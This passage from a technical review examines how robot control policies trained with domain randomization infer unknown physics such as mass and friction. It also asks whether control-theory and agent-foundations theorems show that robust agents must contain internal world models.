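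They trained a policy that received the puck's true properties, then gave it a wrong value for one property at a time and recorded how far its success rate fell. Errors in sliding friction and in the left-right position of the centre of mass reduced the success rate most, while errors in static friction (the resistance before the puck starts moving) reduced it much less.

The method assumes that the effects of different errors are independent, which Aoyama and colleagues list as a limitation. The assumption can fail for the sliding block, where an error in mass can cancel an error in friction. Still, the same procedure would test OpenAI's hypothesis. Researchers could train a block policy and a cube policy that both receive the true mass, then give each a wrong mass and check whether the block policy's performance drops more.

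### One posture for every load

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained walking policies for TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kg and stands on points instead of feet. They trained one policy with narrow ranges of load (−1 to 3 kg) and floor friction (0.4 to 1.2), and another with wide ranges (−1 to 20 kg and 0.05 to 1.5).

The policies were tested in a different simulator, once with 15 kg on the torso (about 80% of the robot's weight) and once on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.25. The robot received a new velocity command every ten seconds, 100 in all, and the score is the share of commands it carried out without failing, averaged over three training runs.

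| Controller | 15 kg load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation, wide ranges | 70% | 95% |
| Policy trained with physics fitted to recorded data | 96% | 0% |
| Policy retrained in a learned model of the test conditions | 97% | 99% |

The policy with wide ranges scored zero even though it never collapsed. Under the load, it sank into a deep crouch and walked on its knees, which lowered its centre of mass and kept it stable. It also crouched on the slippery floor. Dai and colleagues counted this as failure because they wanted upright walking.

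The reward penalized crouching only slightly. Following the requested speed earned up to 1.5 per step, and following the requested turning rate up to 0.75. The penalty for body height was the squared distance from 0.65 m, so a body 30 cm too low lost only 0.09. Each body part other than a foot that touched the ground subtracted another 0.25. A policy that might be carrying 20 kg, and would lose all its future reward if it fell, gave up little by accepting both penalties. Because the same crouch can bear any load in the range, training also does little to make the policy infer which load it has.

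This outcome was not inevitable with these ranges, because a policy trained on them with rapid motor adaptation walked upright most of the time. Its results under the load varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. It was also more cautious than the retrained policy in the last row, with a speed error of 0.44 m/s against 0.24 m/s, and it used about 50% more power. Dai and colleagues also attribute this caution to the wide ranges.

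Byrd and colleagues write that randomization tends to produce overly conservative policies when the dynamics vary widely. The survey *Physical AI* adds that very broad randomization ranges can make policies too conservative without fixing the failures seen on the real robot.

### Policies that never met varied physics

Some robots can handle unfamiliar physics after training in a single simulated world. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a small network without memory to make the four-legged Laikago trot and pace. They used no randomization, and the policies worked on the real robot without further adaptation.

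The tests loaded the robot until it fell, weakened its joint control, delayed its actions and tilted the ground. A policy passed a test if the robot stayed upright for more than ten seconds, even if it did not move at the requested speed.

| Largest disturbance survived | Trot, simulation | Trot, real | Pace, simulation | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
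| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |

The simulated figures average three policies per gait, while the real ones come from one policy per gait because Xie and colleagues worried about damaging the robot. Even so, the policies tolerated larger errors in the physics than other groups covered in training, where mass, for example, typically varied by 20%.

Earlier work on the same robot had failed to transfer similar gaits directly. Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to design choices, such as joint stiffness. The earlier controller produced 220 N·m of torque per radian of joint error and theirs produced 40, so an unexpected bump that displaces a joint by 0.1 radians produces 22 N·m with the earlier controller and 4 N·m with theirs. Their policy also received an estimate of the body's velocity, unlike the earlier one. When they raised the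 stiffness to 160 or removed the velocity estimate, the policies no longer transferred, and randomization alone did not fix this.

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* concludes that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, and that unnecessary randomization makes policies conservative for little gain in robustness. It finds randomization useful for parameters that cause significant problems, and recommends tests in simulation to identify them.

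Laikago tolerates unfamiliar loads through ordinary feedback. It cannot be using system identification, because its controller has no memory apart from the filter that estimates velocity, and nothing in its training required it to distinguish a heavy body from a light one. Carrying an unfamiliar load is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a policy with memory has estimated the load.

The result does not hold for every machine, and Xie and colleagues expected that it might also fail for galloping or jumping. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained without randomization or sensor noise that did about as well in simulation as the full version. On the real bicycle, it caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. The comparison removed noise and randomization together, so it does not show which omission caused the failure.

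In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced an upright pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. The randomized policy scored lower than the fixed-physics policy during training (398 against 428) but higher on 1,000 test episodes with varied physics (643 against 440), although scores varied widely within each group. Randomizing over a narrow range therefore improved performance, at least on tests that resembled the randomized training.

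### Beyond the training range

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states the usual expectation that a randomized policy will perform well in a new environment if the training range covers that environment's true dynamics. Dai and colleagues' wide-range policy did not meet this expectation, even though its ranges covered both test conditions. *Physical AI* adds that a range containing the true value helps little if training almost never draws values near it.

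Policies usually perform worse outside the range they were trained on. The narrow-range policy had trained with loads of at most 3 kg, and with a 15 kg load it toppled backwards soon after starting. On the real robot it failed every trial, both with the load and on an oiled sheet.

One reason adaptation can fail is that a world never included in training starts with a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no observation can raise that probability.

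Suppose the designers train only with masses from 0.5 to 1.5 kg, and the robot meets the frictionless 2 kg block. It pushes with 4 N and then 8 N and measures accelerations of 2 and 4 m/s². The closest match within the range is a 1.5 kg block with friction 0.1, which would accelerate at 1.67 and 4.33 m/s². The ideal belief therefore settles on the heaviest mass in the range and a nonzero friction that makes up for the missing mass.

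A trained network need not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it can still interpret an unfamiliar condition as a familiar one. In Lee and colleagues' walking robot, the decoder represented an unfamiliar payload as a force pressing down on the body. Such a substitute can be good enough to act on. With rapid motor adaptation, the A1 robot carried twice its heaviest training load. In *LOAD*, however, loads heavier than any in training exposed weaknesses in both the estimates and the policy.

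Fitting the physics to data from the test conditions does not always help either. Dai and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of motion, replayed it in a simulator and searched for the added mass and friction that matched it best. This worked for the heavy load. For the slippery floor, the search returned a friction of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the policy trained with that value failed every time. They blame bias in the fitted parameters. The recording and the training also used different simulators, which may treat contact so differently that the best-fitting friction in one is wrong in the other.

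Their own method uses the same recordings to update a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, without estimating a friction coefficient. They then continue training the policy with that network as the simulator. On the real robot, the retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on the oiled sheet. This method adapts by changing weights after half an hour of data collection, rather than by using memory during a run.

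Kumar, Ha and Liu (2021), in *Error-Aware Policy Learning*, had earlier tried to sidestep parameter values in another way. They were designing a hip device that helps a person recover from a push, and a person's muscle response or reaction delay is hard to measure. Their controller works in three steps:

1. The policy proposes an action as if the person matched a reference model.
2. A second network predicts how far the resulting state will drift from the reference over the next few steps.
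3. The policy receives this predicted error and corrects its action.

The policy reportedly transferred to simulated people it had not trained on. But the error network takes as input only the current state, the proposed action and the parameters that engineers can measure. It makes the same prediction for two people who differ only in an unmeasured quantity, so the controller corrects for the typical effect of the unknown physics without identifying how that effect differs for the person it is helping.

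### Physics that changes during an episode

Most training holds the physics fixed for an episode, so the estimate in a policy's memory should become steadily more certain. That certainty slows adaptation if the physics then changes. For the puck that is equally likely to be light or heavy, where each slide favours the true weight by three to one, the odds after ten slides of a light puck are 59,049 to 1. If the puck then becomes heavy, it takes ten more slides to get back to even odds.

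A belief that allows for change recovers faster. Suppose there is a probability $h$ before each slide that the physics is redrawn from the training distribution $\rho$. The ideal belief then mixes in a little of the starting distribution each time, before it takes account of the new evidence:

$$\tilde\beta_t(\mu) = (1 - h)\,\beta_t(\mu) + h\,\rho(\mu)$$

With $h = 0.05$, the odds for the light puck never rise above about 78 to 1, and after a change they shift to favour the heavy puck within three slides. But when nothing has changed, the belief is always slightly less certain than it would otherwise be.

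Training on fixed physics encourages memory that holds on to what it has learned. This could explain why OpenAI's cube policy never fully caught up after a joint broke partway through a trial. Its designers thought the cause might be information "locked in" to the memory. A module that reads only the last half second of motion avoids this problem, but it also discards older evidence that may still be valid.

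*Physical AI* recommends redrawing each parameter as often as it varies in reality. A robot's limb masses can stay fixed for a whole episode, while ground friction should change as the robot walks from one surface to another. If all parameters were redrawn at every step, past observations would carry no information about their values at the next step, so the policy could not use its memory to learn the physics.

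### Exploring in order to identify

The policies described so far mostly gather information about the physics as a by-product of doing the task. This doesn't help when the task allows only one attempt. Aoyama and colleagues' arm needs an estimate of the friction before it strikes the puck, so it has to nudge the puck first, even though the nudge itself brings no reward.

An optimal policy would do this without prompting, because the information leads to higher reward later, but training did not produce that policy. Aoyama and colleagues compared their method with seven others in simulation, averaging results over three training runs.

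| Controller | Success at striking |
|---|---|
| Randomization, no memory | 25.4% |
| Randomization, several recent observations | 35.4% |
| Randomization, LSTM | 23.3% |
| Several recent observations, plus a reward for estimating the properties | 34.8% |
| Student that copies a policy given the true properties | 23.0% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 31.0% |
| Universal policy with an online identifier | 33.7% |
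| Separate exploration policy | 90.1% |

The LSTM did no better than the policy without memory. Policies that had access to past steps developed exploratory pushes, but the reward arrived only after the strike, so it was hard for training to connect a useful push with a later success. The methods that learn from a policy given the true properties failed because that policy never needs to explore, so they do not learn to explore either.

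Aoyama and colleagues split the problem into parts:

1. They train a striking policy that receives the true properties of the puck.
2. They measure how sensitive it is to errors in each property, as described above, and set a tolerance for each one. Properties that matter more get tighter tolerances.
3. They train a second policy to push the puck around within reach. It earns a reward when an LSTM estimator, which trains at the same time, gets every property within its tolerance.
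4. On the robot, the exploration policy runs until the estimates are certain enough, and then the striking policy takes over with the final estimates.

The exploration took less than 1.2 seconds on average and succeeded in 92.3% of cases. The striking policy succeeded in 98.7%, and the product of these two rates, about 91%, is close to the overall result. So a controller with the same sensors and an LSTM can solve this task about 90% of the time, while the success rate of the LSTM trained on task reward alone was about 65 percentage points lower.

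Setting a separate tolerance for each property was essential. Applying the loosest tolerance to every property reduced success at striking to 47.3%. With the tightest applied to all of them, exploration succeeded only 8% of the time, because the policy had to precisely estimate properties that hardly mattered. With separate tolerances, estimates of the less relevant properties stayed poor throughout training, which shows that a controller can succeed without estimating every property well. This does not confirm OpenAI's idea that reward alone is enough to keep irrelevant physics out of a policy's memory, because the designers set the tolerances.

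The robot cannot measure its own estimation error, so it uses the disagreement among $M = 5$ estimator networks. Each one outputs an estimate $\hat\phi_i$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_i^2$, and the combined uncertainty is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat\phi_i - \bar\phi\right)^2$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average estimate. The first term reflects noise in the observations, and the second reflects the limits of the networks themselves.

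On a real KUKA arm, the estimated friction settled at 0.09 for a puck on ball bearings, 0.12 for nylon and 0.15 for aluminium, and the arm hit the target in eight of nine trials. It also succeeded in all three trials with a centred weight inside the puck. Exploration failed when the weight was off centre. The simulator treats the contact between puck and table as a single point, so an off-centre puck mostly spins in simulation, whereas the real one veers away. No value of the simulated parameters reproduces that motion, so a wider training range would not have helped. The uncertainty stayed high in the failed trials, which is a useful warning sign that an ordinary recurrent policy lacks.

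Yu and colleagues reward exploration continuously, by adding a bonus for information to the task reward at every step. The sliding block shows why the choice of bonus matters. Suppose the robot wants the mass and may push a 1 kg block twice. The simple bonus is the mass entry of the Fisher matrix, $\mathcal{I}_{mm}$. Theirs subtracts the part that a change in friction could imitate:

$$\mathcal{I}_{m \mid c} = \mathcal{I}_{mm} - \frac{\mathcal{I}_{mc}^2}{\mathcal{I}_{cc}}$$

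| Two pushes | Simple bonus | Bonus after allowing for friction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 N and 4 N | 32 | 0 |
| 8 N and 8 N | 128 | 0 |
| 4 N and 8 N | 80 | 8 |

The simple bonus favours pushing hard twice, which cannot separate mass from friction, whereas the adjusted bonus favours varying the push. For a full robot, Yu and colleagues first use the matrix to select the parameters that the data can reveal, then apply the same correction for the others.

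In simulation, the method predicted the robots' movements with 22% less error than a version without the correction and 35% less than one that sought information about every parameter equally. Its parameter estimates were often no better. For the four-legged Go1 at the lowest noise level, all three methods had an average parameter error of 8.48, while their prediction errors were 0.29, 0.60 and 1.19, though the last two varied a lot between runs. Average accuracy across many parameters is evidently a poor guide to how well a robot can predict its own motion.

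They also tested the method on a real arm that had to work out the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes and then balance the stack. An error of 2 cm in the centre of mass was enough to topple it. Their method succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 42% when a conventional simulator replaced the learned physics model, 17% without the correction, and 8% for the version that sought information about everything. The exact figures are uncertain because some don't correspond to a whole number of successes in the 18 trials reported per method, but the gaps are wide. The successful robot identified mass and inertia first and friction afterwards, an order that emerged from the changing bonus.

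## How the evidence bears on the internal model principle

The internal model principle is control theory's version of the claim that robustness requires an internal model. It concerns regulation, which means keeping the error, the difference between what the controlled machine (the "plant") does and what it should do, at zero despite outside signals such as a steady wind or a moving target. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved the principle for linear systems. If a controller drives the error to zero against signals that never die away, and still does so after small changes to the plant, then it must receive the error as feedback and contain a copy of the system that generates the signals.

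### What the controller must contain

In discrete time, the outside signals $w$ come from the exosystem, a system that runs by itself and that the controller cannot influence. The plant has state $x$, the controller sends commands $u$ and keeps a memory $z$, and $e$ is the error:

$$w_{t+1} = S w_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + E w_t, \qquad e_t = C x_t + Q w_t$$

$$z_{t+1} = F z_t + G e_t, \qquad u_t = H z_t + K e_t$$

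The error has to shrink to zero from every starting point, both for the given $A$, $B$, $C$, $E$ and $Q$ and for all values close to them. The matrix $F$, which updates the memory, must then include the dynamics of $S$, with a separate copy for each component of the error.

Once regulation has succeeded, the error is zero, so the controller receives no input, but the outside signals still act on the plant. The controller must generate the commands that cancel them from its memory alone, which now evolves as $z_{t+1} = F z_t$. These dynamics must therefore be able to generate any pattern that $S$ can generate.

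### A constant disturbance

For a constant signal, the copy is a single number that stays where it is. Let an error $x$ evolve as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d$$

where $d$ is constant and unknown, like a wind that pushes a drone sideways by the same amount at every step. To hold $x$ at zero, the controller has to keep sending $u = -d$. A controller without memory sends the same command whenever $x = 0$, so it can hold zero for only one value of $d$. With the rule $u_t = -x_t/2$, for example, $x$ settles at $2d$.

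Now add one stored number $z$:

$$u_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}x_t - z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t + \tfrac{1}{16}x_t$$

Write $g_t = d - z_t$ for the part of $d$ that the memory has not yet captured. Substituting gives

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}x_t + g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t - \tfrac{1}{16}x_t$$

How fast this pair shrinks depends on the roots of $(\lambda - \tfrac12)(\lambda - 1) + \tfrac1{16}$, which equals $(\lambda - \tfrac34)^2$. Both roots are ¾, so $x$ and $g$ die away, eventually losing about a quarter of their size at each step. The error goes to zero and $z$ goes to $d$. With $d = 1$ and everything else starting at zero:

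| Step | Error $x$ | Memory $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The memory $z$ ends up holding $d$, although no part of the controller measures $d$. $z$ keeps changing whenever $x$ is not zero, so the system can only come to rest with $x = 0$ and $z = d$. Engineers call this kind of memory an integrator because it adds up past errors. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives the integrator in PID control, the standard method in industry, as the familiar example.

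Knowing $d$ is not enough to remove the error if the plant can change. Suppose a sensor reads $d$ perfectly and the controller uses $u_t = -x_t/2 - d$. This works if commands act exactly as designed, but if they act 10% too strongly, $x$ settles at about $-0.18d$. With the integrator, $z$ settles at $d/1.1$ and the error still goes to zero, as it does for any command strength from just above zero to about four times the design value. The principle includes changes to the plant to rule out controllers that succeed only when exactly calibrated.

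The copy has to match how the signal changes over time, whatever the signal's size. If the wind strengthens by $r$ at every step, the same integrator leaves a constant error of $16r$, because $z$ keeps rising only if $x$ stays above zero. To remove that error, the controller must also store a number for the rate of increase.

### Payload and motor strength

If there is no disturbance and the unknown is instead the strength $b$ of the control, as in the earlier example of an unknown gain, then $x_{t+1} = x_t + b u_t$. At $x = 0$ the right command is zero for every $b$. The memoryless rule $u_t = -x_t/2$ brings $x$ to zero for any $b$ between 0 and 4. A controller therefore does not need to store the gain to regulate $x$ exactly, although one that knows the gain can recover faster from each new push.

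A payload behaves like $d$. In the earlier example based on the A1 robot, a joint settled 0.1 radians short of its target under one load and 0.12 radians short under a heavier one. To hold the joint at the desired position, the policy has to send a target beyond that position by the same offset. The command needed at zero error therefore depends on the load, so the controller must store something that varies with the load.

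Motor strength is a gain, but it matters at zero error whenever the motor must hold a load. If the motor delivers only 90% of its usual torque, the offset for the original load rises to 0.111 radians, the same as for a healthy motor with 11% more load. Exact regulation requires the controller to store the ratio of load to strength, but not the two values separately.

| Parameter | Right command at zero error | Does exact regulation force storage? |
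|---|---|---|
| Payload, offset centre of mass, steady wind | Depends on the parameter | Yes, in combination with motor strength |
| Motor strength | Depends on it only if there is a load to hold | Only in that combination |
| Joint damping, rotational inertia, action delay | The same for every value, if the robot is at rest | No |
| Floor friction | The same for every value, as long as the feet grip | No |

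Tasks that involve movement can change these answers. When an arm slides a block at a steady speed, friction is a constant opposing force, so it acts like $d$. The table does not cover sensor bias. If a joint sensor reads 0.02 radians too high, an integrator will drive the reading to its target and leave the joint 0.02 radians below the target.

Some of the probe results fit this division. The clearest is the result for the thrust-to-weight ratio in Eschmann and colleagues' drone policy. To hold a fixed height, the controller must settle on a fraction of full thrust equal to the reciprocal of this ratio, which is a half for a ratio of 2 and a quarter for a ratio of 4. In Siekmann and colleagues' walking policies, randomization improved the probe's estimate of the pelvis's front-to-back centre of mass, which adds a constant torque, but not its estimate of joint damping, which produces no torque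 at rest.

The evidence fits the principle only loosely, though. The drone policy learned by copying policies made for each drone, so its memory might contain the ratio even if it never had to hover. Siekmann and colleagues varied the centre of mass far more than anything else, which alone could explain their result. The weight of OpenAI's cube is a constant force, but probes could barely read it, perhaps because a hand that grips firmly can hold a cube without matching its weight exactly.

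The copy also need not be in a hidden state. For example, the plant $x_{t+1} = x_t/2 + u_t + d$ partly settles by itself, and the rule $u_t = u_{t-1} - x_t/2$ brings its error to zero for every $d$ while storing only the last command. Many robot policies, including the A1's, receive their previous action as an input. Such a policy could meet the conditions of the theorem on some tasks without any recurrent units, and a search of its hidden layers would then miss the internal model.

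### Zero error and good average reward

The linear theorem is about controllers whose error goes exactly to zero. Robot policies earn a high average reward over a range of physics, and the reward usually tolerates some error. Peng and colleagues' arm, for example, received no penalty once the puck was close enough to the target.

The constant disturbance shows how much a tolerance matters. Let $d$ lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the controller follow the rule $u_t = -x_t - z_t$, so the next error is $d - z_t$. Suppose the memory can hold only a few fixed values, and the controller picks the best one after its first step.

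- With the single value 0, the error can be as large as 1.
- With the values −½ and ½, it is at most ½.
- With −¾, −¼, ¼ and ¾, it is at most ¼.

A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ thus requires $1/\varepsilon$ values, or $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Zero tolerance requires unlimited precision, and a tolerance of 1 requires no memory. A loose tolerance might explain why the probes of OpenAI's hand found only about one bit of information on cube size, but nobody measured how precisely the hand needed to know the size. The theorem cannot predict how much a robot should store, because its conclusion depends on the tolerance being zero.

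The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly a controller must remove the error. The integrator above takes about 20 steps to learn $d$, and its error grows before it shrinks. A controller that remembers its last reading and command could compute $d = x_1 - x_0 - u_0$ after one step and bring the error to zero on the next. The short episodes in Peng and colleagues' work favor the faster method, so the robots may identify physics faster than exact regulation requires but store it less precisely.

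Noise creates a further mismatch. The more abstract versions of the principle require the controller to run on its own, without using its sensors, once the error is gone. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, point out that a controller that uses noisy error feedback and has to stay within a margin can't do this, because it must keep reacting to the noise. Nearly every robot in this literature has a controller of this kind.

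They also find it hard to motivate the assumption that, in the final regulated condition, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. A robot carrying a fixed load violates this assumption as soon as it walks, because the load stays the same while the legs pass through every phase of the stride. One could repair the assumption by counting the rhythm of the gait as part of the environment, but then the theorem's "environment" would include much of what the robot itself does.

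### What counts as a model

Wonham's 2018 version uses only sets and functions. Let $\alpha_E$ be the rule that moves the exosystem one step forward, $\alpha_C$ the rule that moves the controller forward when the error is zero, and $\gamma$ the function that gives the controller state that accompanies each exosystem state. If regulation is perfect and the other conditions hold, then

$$\alpha_C(\gamma(w)) = \gamma(\alpha_E(w))$$

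and $\gamma$ never sends two exosystem states to the same controller state. Stepping the world and then looking up the controller state gives the same answer as looking it up and then stepping the controller. In the disturbance example, $w$ is $d$, $\gamma(d) = d$, and both rules leave their number unchanged, so the equation reads $d = d$. If commands act with strength $b$, $\gamma(d)$ becomes $d/b$ and the equation still holds.

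A constant therefore counts as a model if it stays constant and would differ if the world differed. *the internal model principle a straightforward explanation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar deflating point. It summarises the mathematics as a correspondence between two systems that evolve together, one running on its own, and treats the words "controller" and "modelling" as an interpretation added to it. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, goes further and argues that the definition is so permissive that it covers systems that use no internal model, so the principle gives no evidence that an agent needs one. Wonham himself wrote that the principle captures only a primitive intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning open, but the robot policies are interesting because they adapt.

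Baltieri and colleagues connect the control theorist's notion of a model with the Bayesian one. They interpret each controller state as a belief, meaning the set of world states that could accompany it. In the disturbance example, $z = 1$ corresponds to the belief that $d = 1$. They prove that these beliefs update consistently, as a Bayesian filter's would, but this filter is very simple. Its beliefs list possible states without assigning them probabilities, no two beliefs overlap, and observations do not affect the updates, because the controller has stopped using them.

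The ideal belief about a puck's mass, by contrast, gives some weight to several masses and changes with every slide. Because such beliefs overlap and depend on observations, they are an ordinary case of Bayesian updating and fall outside the special case that the internal model principle covers. A recurrent policy in its first few seconds is closer to the ordinary case. The principle describes what a controller holds after it has finished learning, while most of the robot evidence concerns how it learns.

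In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) state the principle in terms of prediction instead of regulation. They call a robot's internal system surpriseless if its internal state always determines the next sensor reading. They prove that if every combined state of robot and world is reachable from every other, the internal system is surpriseless exactly when it and the environment match step for step, a relation known as bisimulation. The theory is discrete and deterministic.

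A surpriseless memory would have to distinguish a light puck from a heavy one, since the same push moves them different distances. It would also have to keep every other difference that could ever show up in the sensors, which a task reward doesn't require. Pan and colleagues' stair-climbing policy, which learned to reconstruct its own sensor readings, comes closer to Weinstein and colleagues' condition than any policy trained on reward alone. Weinstein and colleagues also note that a system that records its entire history is surpriseless in any environment. Mikulik and colleagues found a similar pattern in untrained networks, which tend to give each history its own state.

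### Theorems about robust and general agents

A newer group of theorems, called selection theorems, derives facts about a system's structure from the fact that it was selected for its behaviour. These theorems start from an agent's good performance across many situations and derive what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that performs well after any of a large set of changes to its environment. They imagine being able to ask it for its decision under every mixture of changes, and they record the mixtures at which the decision flips. These tipping points determine the probabilities and the cause-and-effect links in the environment, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if its regret is small. (Regret is the shortfall from the best possible performance.)

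The setting of Richens and Everitt's theorem resembles domain randomization, and the shifts they list include changes to the transition function, the rule that gives the next state. But their proof requires that the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its payoff, as when a doctor's diagnosis leaves the disease unchanged. A robot that pushes a puck changes where the puck is, so the theorem leaves out almost all robot control. The agent in the proof also has a separate policy for each change, as if it had been told what changed. A policy that receives the true mass and friction as inputs is in that position, but a recurrent policy has to infer them from its observations.

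Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions that change the world, and vary the goal instead of the physics. Their agent can follow instructions with several steps, and its choice between two incompatible goals shows how it expects the world to respond. In the puck example, the agent must push the puck ten times from the same spot and choose in advance between "at most $k$ pushes send it over the line" and "more than $k$ do". The value of $k$ at which a good agent switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" reveals the probability that a push succeeds. If the probability is 0.9, it switches at $k = 9$, and if it is 0.3, at $k = 3$.

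For an agent that achieves all goals of up to $n$ steps with a failure rate at most $\delta$ above the unavoidable one (in relative terms), they prove that the transition probability $P$ recovered in this way has an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The bound on the error in a recovered transition probability is about 0.105 when $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$. No transition probabilities can be recovered from agents that care only about the immediate next state, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents do not need a model. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely on some goals.

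The theorem assumes a finite world with a fixed transition rule, in which the agent sees the full state and can reach every state from every other. A puck of unknown mass breaks at least one of these conditions. If the mass is part of the state, the agent cannot see the full state, and it cannot get from a state with a light puck to one with a heavy puck. If the mass is not part of the state, the transition rule changes from episode to episode. The goals also differ, since most of the robots had one kind of task, with at most a target or a velocity as input. Richens and colleagues add that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals, because only new environments can require knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. They studied nearly the reverse of the robots' situation, which combines varied environments with narrow goals.

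Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to the situation of the robots. His agents may act at random, see only part of the world's state, and need to do well only on average. They bet on what will happen if a certain series of actions follows. Take two histories that end in the same observation, one with a light puck and one with a heavy one, and suppose a given push sends the light puck over the line with probability 0.9 and the heavy one with probability 0.1. A memory that treats the two histories alike has to place the same bet on both. Whatever it bets, its average success is 0.5, when 0.9 was available, a relative loss of 44%. In general, if the right bet wins with probability at least ½ + $\gamma$ in each history and such pairs make up a share $q$ of the test cases, then the average regret $\bar\delta$ of a policy that merges them satisfies

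$$\bar\delta \;\geq\; q\,\frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

If these pairs make up a tenth of the cases, a policy with average regret below 4.4% cannot merge all of them. One of Nayebi's corollaries applies this to hidden regimes that differ in which bet is right. A light puck and a heavy puck are two such regimes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also addresses the partly observed case.

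The result is strong because it does not require perfect performance, but Nayebi stresses that a theorem of this sort cannot guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. If one medium push gets both pucks close enough to the target, the same action works for both, and the bound does not require the agent to distinguish them. A network that happens to give every history its own state would also satisfy the bound, whether or not it was trained.

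### Internal models or well-tuned feedback

The robot policies can reasonably be seen as evidence that robustness selects for internal models. Nayebi's bound explains why training in varied worlds should produce a memory that distinguishes them when the differences matter. Probes of OpenAI's robot hand found information about these differences in a policy that had never received the physical values, and erasing the memory slowed the hand down. The estimates are partial, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and that even action policies can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world.

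On this view, we should also not expect to find the whole model in the hidden state. A physics simulator consists of general equations and a few constants, and a recurrent policy could be similar, with the general part in its fixed weights and the constants in its memory. A probe that decodes the constants would then recover the only part of the model that has to change between worlds.

The opposing view is that these policies are well-tuned feedback controllers with a few adjustable settings. Xie and colleagues' Laikago carried heavy loads without any memory beyond a velocity filter, and Peng and colleagues' memoryless policy usually got the puck to its target. Some policies do hold a useful number in memory, but so does an industrial controller with an integrator, and few engineers would say that such a controller understands the wind it corrects for. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist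 Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act well by sensing and reacting without representing anything. Weinstein and colleagues describe a related objection from enactivists, a school in the philosophy of cognitive science, who argue that an internal structure does not represent the environment just because it resembles it.

Part of this disagreement is over what counts as an internal model. By the control theorist's definition, an integrator is an internal model, and a policy that learns how much torque a payload requires has one too. Richens and colleagues require a model to predict the next state for any state and action, and a stored thrust-to-weight ratio falls far short of that. Under the weaker definition, the conclusion that trained policies have internal models is well supported, but it is little evidence of understanding. The robot experiments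 have hardly tested the stronger claim, which would be important if true.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it is also about what else the policy can do with the stored information. Suppose a policy has learned, during ordinary pushing, how heavy its puck is. If it uses that estimate only to choose the next push, "well-tuned feedback" is a fair description. If it can also use the estimate for a goal it has not pursued with that puck, such as choosing whichever of two targets it is more likely to reach, then the estimate serves as part of a predictive model.

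Researchers could use the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues to test whether a policy has a predictive model or has only stored a setting for its next push. They could train a recurrent pushing policy on many goals and many masses, let it handle a new puck for a few seconds, and then have it choose between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" successful pushes. A policy that had only stored a setting would switch at the same $k$ for every puck. One with a predictive model would switch at a higher $k$ for pucks that are easier to move, and copying its memory from a light-puck run into a heavy-puck run should raise the switching point. Richens and colleagues warn that arguments from interventions on an agent's internal states risk circularity, because they assume that the agent behaves sensibly under intervention. The worry has less force here, because the researchers would measure whether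 the choice shifts instead of assuming it.
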